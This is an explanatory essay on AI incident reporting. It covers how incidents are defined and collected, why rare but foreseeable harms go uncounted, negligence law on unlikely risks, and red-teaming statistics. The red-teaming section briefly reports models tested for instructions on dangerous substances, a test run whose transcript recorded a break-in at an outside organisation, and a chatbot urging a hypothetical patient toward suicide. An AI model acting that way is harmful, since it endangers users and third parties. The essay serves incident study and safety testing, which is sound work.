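# Foreseeable but unlikely AI harms: why they go unreported and what incident disclosure reveals

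## What an AI incident is and how one becomes known

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Examples include wrongful arrests after a faulty face match and court papers citing cases that an AI drafting tool made up. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), called "AI incident" an "emerging term". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that it had no agreed definition.

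People collect AI incidents to learn from them, as aviation and nuclear power have long done with their own failures. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents, in late 2018, when AI had no systematic record of its failures and companies were repeating one another's mistakes. Collecting incidents is still necessary when systems are tested before release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some serious harm through, so somebody has to watch what happens once people are using the product.

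What the watchers find depends on what they have agreed to count.

### Harm, near misses and hazards

The OECD's definition is the one policymakers borrow most readily. It requires that an AI system directly or indirectly cause actual harm of one of four kinds: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda add clarifications that broaden the definition. Harm to mental health counts as harm to health. Misuse and use outside the system's intended purpose are also covered, so an injury caused by a product's medical advice can count even if the product was never meant to give any. The definition also covers events involving agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps to reach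 a goal, for instance by browsing websites, running programs and sending messages.

The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm but did not. A near miss, meaning an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so, therefore counts as a hazard, not an incident. The OECD's public monitor also lists as a hazard Tesla's plan, announced in February 2026, to bring driverless taxis to Europe. According to a machine-written note, no incident had occurred but the deployment raised plausible future risks. So a count of hazards combines very different events, such as a car stopping a metre short of a child and a company announcing a plan.

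The AI Incident Database defines an incident differently, as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. To decide whether AI is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm counts as an incident if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it.

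In the guide's examples of that last condition, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power has produced a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually has not. A bank clerk who stops a customer from wiring money to a fraudster using a cloned voice has prevented a near harm from becoming a real one. The rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards did their job. It also usually excludes cases where a safeguard only just worked, though an engineer could learn a good deal from them.

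The same editors have a separate category, the "issue", for risks that have not yet turned into an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that they added it because, two years after the public launch, the review queue had a backlog of reports describing a danger but no occurrence. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) call issues "incidents waiting to happen" and write that they expected to bring the category into line with the OECD's hazards. The October 2026 edition of the guide still uses the term "issue".

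A third definition comes from AIAAIC, a repository whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the other two. For AIAAIC, an event is an incident only if it "becomes public". It must also be a sudden crisis, emergency, loss or disruption, and must either cause harm or have the potential to, so unrealised harm counts here as well. Read literally, the first condition excludes any injury that nobody hears about. That is workable for a repository of public controversies, but a poor rule for estimating how much harm there is.

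Two of the three definitions include at least some harm that did not happen, while the OECD's classifies it separately. Most legal definitions are narrower than any of these and require serious harm to have already occurred.

### Reporting, notification and publication

Disclosure is the general word for telling others about an incident, and it covers three acts. Reporting means telling an authority, such as a regulator; notification means telling the people affected; and publication means telling the public.

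Each of the three can easily happen without the others. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. A company can meet that duty in full and leave no trace that a journalist or researcher could find. Newspapers also publish stories about harms that no one had reported to any authority. And a hospital might write to every patient whose scan a faulty tool had misread without telling the regulator or the press.

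Which act matters depends on what the information is for. The uses Wei and Heim list include preventing a repeat, spotting new kinds of risk and helping insurers price policies. A regulator with the power to order a fix needs a report. A patient who ought to see a doctor needs a notification, because a database entry will not help her if she never reads it. Outside researchers and rival companies, who might be about to make the same mistake, depend on publication.

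Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, commonly release a system card with each new model. This document describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, but it is published before most of the uses that could cause harm. Companies know the most about their own systems, yet they seldom report harm after it occurs. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

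### The public collections

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from a handful of public collections, and these lean heavily on the news.

Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to base a new entry on a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure where one exists, and otherwise on independent reporting. Such documents are often missing, and media reports supply much of the evidence. The companies concerned have also been invited to add their side, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), this has produced "very few official responses".

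The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor, uses software for most of the editing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or neither. Of about 1,000 groups a day, at most a few dozen remain. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide, and it plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

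AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, grew into a public-interest repository independent of government and industry. Its entries draw on a somewhat wider range of sources, which *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes as "media, research, legal and other reports".

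MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its entries from the AI Incident Database, a separate project, and classifies them by type of risk and by severity across ten categories of harm. This makes the data easier to analyse, but the tracker has no other source of incidents, so an event that the database's editors never heard of is missing from both.

None of the people running these projects claims to catch everything. In a round-up of recent entries, the AI Incident Database (2026) described its work as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". Nearly every bridge collapse or aeroplane crash would be recorded, because such events are large, sudden and publicly visible. Harms from software that millions of people use alone at home are easier to miss.

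### One use in a million

Suppose a popular chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and once in every million uses someone follows the advice and is harmed. If the chatbot has 100 million uses a week, about 100 people are harmed each week, or about 5,200 a year.

The danger to any single user is tiny. Someone who asked this chatbot ten questions a day could expect to use it for about 270 years before being harmed. These figures are made up, but incident editors recognise the pattern. Paeth and colleagues observe that when a language model has millions of monthly users, even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of them.

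The definitions above sort the chatbot's bad answers in different ways, depending on what happens after the user reads one.

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user follows the advice and comes to harm | Incident | Incident, once a public source describes it | Incident, once it becomes public |
| The user is about to take a dangerous dose and a pharmacist steps in | Hazard | Incident (near harm), if a source documents the intervention | Potential harm can count, once the event becomes public |
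| The user reads the answer and ignores it | Hazard, if injury could plausibly have followed | Usually an issue or a product error | Doubtful, since there is no disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |

Even in the top row, the count is uncertain. A hundred injuries in a week, all from the same flaw, could be a hundred incidents or one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people among the field's unsolved problems. The AI Incident Database uses the term "variant" for a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with much the same causes and harm. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. On that reading, the chatbot's 5,200 injuries might amount to a single serious incident, though none of the people injured would have seen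 their own injury as part of one.

A statistic would not be enough either. Suppose a researcher calculated the one-in-a-million rate from a large survey without identifying any patient. Atherton and McGregor direct editors to file such aggregate studies as issues, because they report a pattern rather than a specific event. This is sensible, since an entry has to state what happened, where and when. But it also means that the database could contain solid evidence of thousands of injuries without counting any of them as incidents.

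Suppose one of the hundred people harmed this week took a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended. The company may have kept the conversation and can see the recommendation, but it can't tell from the log whether he took the dose after closing the window. The doctor who treats him sees a poisoning and has no particular reason to ask where the idea came from. The patient is the one person placed to connect the poisoning to the advice, if he is well enough, realises that the advice was the cause, and can think of anyone to tell. His family may find the conversation on his phone weeks later, or never look. Regulators and journalists learn of the case only if the company, the doctor, the patient or his family tells them.

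Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of harm are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the firms that build products on top of a model, and none of them can see all the signs. Automatic monitoring is only a partial remedy. They cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of the reports. Engineers were already watching those services, whereas an injury in somebody's kitchen would not trigger any automatic alert.

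The hundred people do not know about one another. They live in different towns, went to different hospitals and asked about different drugs. Each case on its own looks like one person's unlucky mistake. To recognise the flaw behind them, someone would have to compare the chatbot's conversations with the medical records, and normally nobody has both.

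## Unforeseen events and foreseeable unlikely harms

A company that launches a medical chatbot can foresee that it might recommend a dangerous dose, because doctors, textbooks and websites have all made that mistake. The poisonings in the example above are therefore a foreseeable low-probability harm, meaning that somebody could reasonably have anticipated harm of that type, though it is unlikely in any single use. An unforeseen rare event is one of a type that nobody in a position to act had anticipated.

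After an accident, the company responsible has an obvious reason to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Sometimes the claim is true, but it is harder to check than the two definitions suggest.

### Black swans, grey swans and perfect storms

An unforeseen event is popularly called a black swan, a phrase the former trader Nassim Taleb made famous. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) lists three attributes of such an event. It lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact, and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable.

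In the book's *Glossary*, Taleb also defines a milder category, the grey swan, as a black swan that "we can somewhat take into account", although nobody can work out all its properties or calculate its odds precisely. His examples are earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes. Like grey swans, the chatbot's bad doses are expected, but no single one has an extreme impact.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of engineering at Stanford, thinks people use the black swan label far too freely. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), she criticizes industry and government for using both metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before managing a risk. A perfect storm is a rare combination of familiar events. *Black Swans* (2017), a risk report by the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, describes the one behind the film of that name, in which a storm from the United States,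 a cold front from the north and the remains of a tropical storm met over the Atlantic. Each kind of weather occurs regularly, so experts can estimate how often all three will coincide.

Paté-Cornell uses the two metaphors for two kinds of uncertainty. Black swans come from missing knowledge, and perfect storms come from randomness, like that of dice. She considers very few events to be real black swans. The Stanford news release *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), which describes her paper, names the AIDS virus as one. It contrasts this with the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where the plant's designers had ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that produced waves of similar size.

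Fukushima also counts against Taleb's argument about the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that if the risk had been reasonably conceivable the day before, the attacks would not have happened, because fighter planes would have been circling and cockpit doors would have been bulletproof. This assumes that people act on what they can foresee, but often they do not, sometimes because they decide that acting would cost too much.

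Paté-Cornell's remedy is to break a system into parts, estimate how often each fails and pay close attention to failures that tend to occur together. Suppose a chatbot causes a poisoning only when three things coincide: the user has kidney disease (1 conversation in 100), the chatbot loses track of that fact (1 in 1,000), and no pharmacist checks the dose (1 in 10). If the three are independent, the risk is one in a million conversations. But people with kidney disease may have longer conversations, and the chatbot may be more likely to lose track in long conversations. If it forgets in 1 in 100 of their conversations, the risk rises tenfold to one in 100,000, even though the three conditions are the same. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones.

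### Whose surprise?

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015), by Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. The same event can therefore surprise one person and not another. Taleb makes this point with a turkey, as the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Black swan* recounts. After 1,000 days of regular feeding, slaughter comes as a complete surprise to the turkey but not to the butcher.

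Aven distinguishes three ways of being surprised. An "unknown unknown" is a type of event that nobody knew about, such as a new virus. An "unknown known" is one that other people knew about but the person affected did not. In the third case, people know about a type of event but judge it so improbable that they do not expect it.

The Norwegian report, to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates these kinds of event with a man called John who drinks from a water container that turns out to hold poison. If he never considered the possibility, although such accidents are well known, the poison was an unknown known. If he had considered it but judged the probability negligible, he knew it could happen but did not expect it to.

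Unknown knowns matter a good deal for AI incidents. If a company finds in its logs that its chatbot has confused milligrams with micrograms and keeps this to itself, the same failure will surprise engineers at a rival company.

An unlikely event should also be less surprising when there are more opportunities for it to happen. The Norwegian report considers an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one oil installation. Across 100 installations, the probability is about 1 in 100. More generally, if each use of a product carries an independent probability *p* of harm, the probability of at least one harm in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million harm, that probability is 63% after a million uses and 99.3% after five million. A chatbot with 100 million uses a week reaches five million in under nine hours.

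So the patient may be surprised by a harm that the company should have expected. The Norwegian report warns against fatalism, though, since no physical law requires a large leak every so many years and an operator can lower the probability through safety work. The formula also assumes that harms occur independently. If a flaw appears only in one language, or only after an update, its harms will come in clusters, and a month without incidents is weak evidence that the product is safe.

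### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts dealt with unlikely harms long before AI. Under negligence law, people must take reasonable care against harm they could reasonably foresee, and judges have had to decide how small a risk must be before it is reasonable to ignore it.

The best-known American answer comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for law students, a barge sank in January 1944 after a tug crew accidentally set it adrift while the man employed to watch it was ashore. The court considered whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by the size of the loss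 (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the chatbot's 100 injuries in 100 million weekly uses cost an average of $50,000 each. The expected loss is $5 million a week, or five cents per use. Checking every suggested dose against a drug reference might cost $1 million a week, or one cent per use. Because the check costs less than the expected loss, the company has a duty to its users to run the check.

Now suppose the check catches only half the bad doses and costs three cents per use. Its total cost, $3 million, is still below the total expected loss but above the $2.5 million of harm it would prevent. Economists today would usually compare the cost with the harm prevented, and so would not require the check. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand himself used differed somewhat from the modern one.

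Whether a flaw counts as negligence also depends on how widely the product is used. If the check costs $20,000 a week however many people use the chatbot, a developer with 100 million weekly uses plainly has a duty to run it. A hobbyist with 1,000 weekly uses does not, because the expected loss is only $50 a week.

In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a batsman hit a ball out of the ground and it struck a woman standing outside her house. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee another, but the chance of hitting somebody was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it. Lord Reid declined to consider what precautions would have cost. He said that people should not play cricket there at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

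He qualified this in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. Engineers had let furnace oil spill from a ship into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. Oil of that kind is very hard to ignite on water, so the risk was small. But a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing and saved the oil.

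Both decisions weaken the chatbot developer's position. In *Bolton v Stone* the judges considered the danger to anyone on the road, not just Miss Stone. On that approach, the developer could not rely only on the one-in-a-million risk to each user and would have to defend a hundred injuries a week. If an inexpensive check was available, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* would make even a much lower number hard to defend.

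Two AI laws use the word "foreseeable" without attaching a probability to it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended uses that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". California's 2025 law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk in part as "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The chatbot's 5,200 injuries a year fall outside California's definition, even if they are foreseeable, because each is a separate incident.

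All of these tests depend on somebody, usually the developer, knowing the probability. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people cannot predict how AI systems will fail, because the systems sound human but fail in ways that humans do not. Developers could find out by testing, but they have little incentive to do so, since test results can later show what they knew. Rane proposes that courts ask what a developer should have known, and that regulators require tests and publication of the results. That seems right, because a rule that counted only actual knowledge would reward companies for not testing.

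### Why AI law neglects unlikely harms

Negligence cases begin after somebody has suffered harm. Legislators could act earlier, and *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) gives several reasons why they tend not to. People find it hard to reason about low probabilities and the distant future. Conventional risk analysis lets policymakers dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to measure. Catastrophic risks often span several agencies, none of them clearly responsible. Elections also give politicians little reason to spend money on a disaster that will probably not happen during their term.

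Kolt does not expect the market to fill the gap. AI companies race one another, and a company that delays a product for safety bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. He gives the example of AI tools that write code with security holes. The people who suffer most are the users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool and would struggle to prove that it was to blame. Each may have lost too little to sue, even if their combined losses are large, and a very large loss might exceed anything the developer or its insurer could pay.

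To correct this, Kolt proposes that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a range of scalable methods, keep experimenting, and give more weight to worst cases in cost-benefit analysis. Some of his criticism is out of date, because he was writing about the European Commission's 2021 proposal and the AI Act as adopted includes duties for general-purpose models. His account of the incentives holds up better, and it applies to small, scattered harms at least as well as to catastrophes.

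His title is less convincing. Kolt's examples include drug-discovery software used to design chemical weapons and farming systems that cause widespread crop failure. He cites researchers who had already described both in the scientific literature, so by Taleb's definition these dangers are hardly black swans. Kolt also lists the Covid-19 pandemic as a black swan, but *The black swan paradox* (2025) notes that Taleb rejected that label. Most of what Kolt wants governments to prepare for is foreseeable and neglected, which strengthens his case for preparing.

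### Type and detail

Somebody may have foreseen AI-assisted weapons in general without foreseeing any particular weapon, attacker or date. Whether an event was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically it is described.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico has been classed both as an unforeseen event and as one that people were warned about. Any risk analyst would consider an oil well blowout, but the Norwegian report treats the accident as a black swan because it involved an unforeseen combination of failures: the crew misjudged pressure tests and missed signs of fluid entering the well, the diverter failed to carry the gas away, and the valve meant to seal the well did not seal it. *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, published by GARP, a professional association of risk managers, lists the same spill among disasters that followed largely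 unheeded warnings. The two accounts don't disagree about the facts; they differ because the Norwegian report describes the exact sequence of failures, while GARP describes the general danger.

Courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but a child burning himself on a lamp was easy to foresee, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal found the employer not liable. A cover had slipped into a bath of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody then understood threw the liquid over a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court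 treated an eruption as a different type of harm. It is not obvious why the court separated the eruption from a splash when the explosion in *Hughes* was treated as the same type of harm as an ordinary burn from a lamp.

The level of detail used to describe an AI incident can determine whether it counts as unforeseen before anyone looks at the evidence. Every incident is new if it is described in enough detail, such as the exact answer a chatbot gave a particular man about a particular drug, and none is new if the description is broad enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 categories drawn from an earlier synthesis of 1,725 documented risks, and it would be hard to find a way of harming a person with AI that fits none of them.

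A sensible level of detail for judging whether a harm was foreseeable is the one at which a precaution would have worked. Checking doses against a drug reference prevents a wrong dose of a heart drug even if nobody predicted problems with heart drugs in particular. "Wrong dose" is therefore specific enough, while "harmful output" is too vague for an engineer to know what to build. By the same standard, the drillers of Deepwater Horizon did not need to predict the full sequence of failures, since a valve that sealed the well would have helped regardless of the earlier mistakes.

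### Hindsight and the written record

Even when an accident is described at the right level of detail, the people judging it already know that it happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. A judge who has just seen photographs of an injury, for example, will have trouble estimating how likely it seemed the year before. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, blames the way memory stores the past as a compressed story, and argues that this distortion keeps people from learning properly.

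The best protection against hindsight bias is a dated record of forecasts, tests and near misses, because it shows what people knew before the outcome could influence them. Kolt cites a test from October 2020 in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3, acting as a medical chatbot, advised a hypothetical patient to kill himself. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after conversations with a different chatbot. The test shows that chatbot developers could have known about the danger more than two years earlier, though it does not prove that the second chatbot caused the man's death.

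*The Wagon Mound* litigation shows how much a finding of foreseeability can depend on the evidence brought to court. In 1961, the owner of a dock lost a case over a fire because the judges accepted that the engineers of the ship that spilled the oil could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. The dock's own welding had probably started the fire, so its lawyers could hardly argue that the danger was foreseeable without inviting the reply that their client should have foreseen it too. The owners of ships damaged in the fire did not have this problem, and they later won their own case with different evidence.

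An old warning is weak evidence that a company should have acted if it was only one entry in a long list of risks. People have documented thousands of AI risks, so somebody will have predicted almost any harm, and most of the predictions will not have come true by any given date. A failure in the company's own test, or a near miss involving the same product, is much stronger evidence.

### Estimating probabilities without a track record

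A developer can measure how often a chatbot gets doses wrong, but analysts have to rely on judgement to estimate how likely an event is when it has never happened.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm for 2025 to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

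The experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to about 12%, four other risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

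These numbers are less exact than they look. Saeri and colleagues call them summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. They report that the results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a true figure of 2% where the experts gave 20%. Forecasting tournaments estimated 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but used a much stricter definition that required 800 million deaths. The ranking of risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

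"Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to the man who follows a chatbot's medical advice, ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have stood out more, or that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about.

A survey of this kind can only cover risks that somebody has listed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat, with each round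 moving some events from unimagined to imagined.

The model for this is an exercise that American insurers already carry out for terrorism. In a government questionnaire, they estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a wind from the southwest. They are not asked how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate that too, which is harder.

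They start from a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss by time *t* is X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*), where N(*t*) is the number of events by then and each Z is the loss from one event. The expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. For the chatbot, that is 100 injuries a week times $50,000, or $5 million a week, the same figure as in the Hand formula. An insurer can calculate this because it knows what a poisoning is and roughly what one costs, but nobody can estimate Z for a catastrophe they cannot describe.

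It is less clear whether the method would work in practice, since Carpenter and colleagues support it with a mathematical model. Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Separating the writers from the underwriters should help, as should asking for probabilities at all, because people then have to weigh a frightening story against a numerical estimate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some events will remain unimagined.

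### Preparing for a known type of harm

A developer that expects wrong doses can prepare for them before launch. It can write several thousand questions about medicines and have pharmacists mark the answers. It can also set up a complaint category for dosing errors and record how many conversations concern medicines, so that it can later calculate how often dosing errors are reported. A regulator can add "wrong dose" to a reporting form so that doctors working separately put the same error in the same category.

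An organisation cannot test for a type of harm that nobody has thought of, and reporting forms will have no category for it, so the first cases will be recorded under "other" or not at all. The organisation can still prepare in general by keeping good logs, ensuring that systems can be shut down quickly and inviting reports of anything odd. The Norwegian report calls this capacity "resilience" and acknowledges that it is difficult to measure.

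Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors and regulators needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let them count and compare the harms of drugs. A doctor who suspects that a new medicine has damaged a patient's liver now knows which test to order and how to record the result, but has no equivalent routine when a chatbot's advice may have harmed a patient.

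## Red-teaming: looking for rare failures before release

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. A developer that has tested its chatbot on several thousand questions about medicines still needs people to look for mistakes its staff didn't think of.

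A red team can show that a danger exists by getting one dangerous answer, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that the danger is absent, because a few thousand attempts are a tiny sample of what millions of people will type.

### How an exercise runs

The team begins by choosing which harms to look for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether Anthropic's models would explain how to make 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A short list like this makes the answers easier to judge, but the results don't cover any substance left off it. For the medical chatbot, a team might list wrong doses, dangerous combinations of drugs and failures to send someone to hospital.

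The team then recruits people who understand those harms, or has a language model write the attempts. The team also decides which version of the product to test, because a chatbot with a filter on its answers may behave quite differently from the underlying model, and adding web search may change its behavior again.

Testers need a rule for deciding which outputs count as failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a keyword tied to the substance. This is quick, but it could also count an answer that warns people away from the substance. A lower threshold or a longer list of keywords would raise the measured failure rate even if the model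 stayed the same.

Next the team rates how serious each failure is, which it often can't do from the output alone. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues consider the model's error ordinary and trace the severity to the school's procedure, under which nobody checked the alert before the police responded. A red team that tested only the image software would have recorded only that it misidentified a bag of chips.

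Finally, the developer tries to fix the fault by retraining the model, adding a filter or, for wrong doses, checking each answer against a drug reference. The team then repeats its old prompts to test the fix. It should also write new ones, since a fix may cover only the wording that exposed the fault.

### Experts, crowds and models

A pharmacist knows which drugs have similar names and which tablets come in two strengths, so she can find in an afternoon a model failure that a thousand laypeople would miss. But such experts are few and have little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to METR (2026), its staff could run the model for ten business days. They relied mainly on what Anthropic told them, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was measuring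 how well the model could do AI research rather than looking for harmful answers, but an expert red team works under much the same limits.

Government institutes do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how Anthropic's models behave when they carry out cyberattacks in exercises. Some of these exercises reached real outside systems, as did a few of Anthropic's own.

Crowdworkers are cheaper and more varied. In an early exercise at Anthropic, described by Ganguli and colleagues in 2022, they made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers out of chat models. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed the practice and found so little agreement on what an exercise should cover that they asked in their title whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater".

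The public also finds model failures, usually after release. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reliably answer easy questions. The researchers, who work at Google, started with social media posts in which people showed off elementary mistakes by newly released models, then wrote new questions in the same spirit. Collecting such posts is a good way to learn what makes a model look foolish, but people are less likely to post about a wrong dose of a heart drug, because it isn't funny and most of them wouldn't notice the error.

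Automated red-teaming uses one model to write prompts intended to elicit failures from another. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions for each dangerous substance, far more than a panel of chemists would write. But the instructions and the model's habits limit how varied the questions are. Automated review of transcripts can also miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-run search for test runs with internet access overlooked a batch of transcripts, including one that recorded a break-in at an outside organisation.

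A sensible developer would use all three. Experts would choose where to look, models would run tests in large numbers, and experts would check whatever the models flag.

### What a clean result proves

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one harm in *n* independent uses, also gives the chance that *n* random tests will catch a failure. Suppose the chatbot recommends a harmful dose once in a million uses and the developer runs 10,000 tests. The chance of seeing a failure is 1 − (0.999999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, so about 99 in 100 such developers would find nothing and release the product.

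A developer that finds no failures in *n* trials can still estimate an upper limit for the failure rate, *p*. Statisticians usually use the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in *n*, a result known as the rule of three.

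The table applies both calculations to the chatbot, with its 100 million uses a week.

| Random tests | Chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure | Upper limit on the rate if no test fails | Failures a week at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in a million | 300 |
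| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But a developer that found no failures in 10,000 tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures a week.

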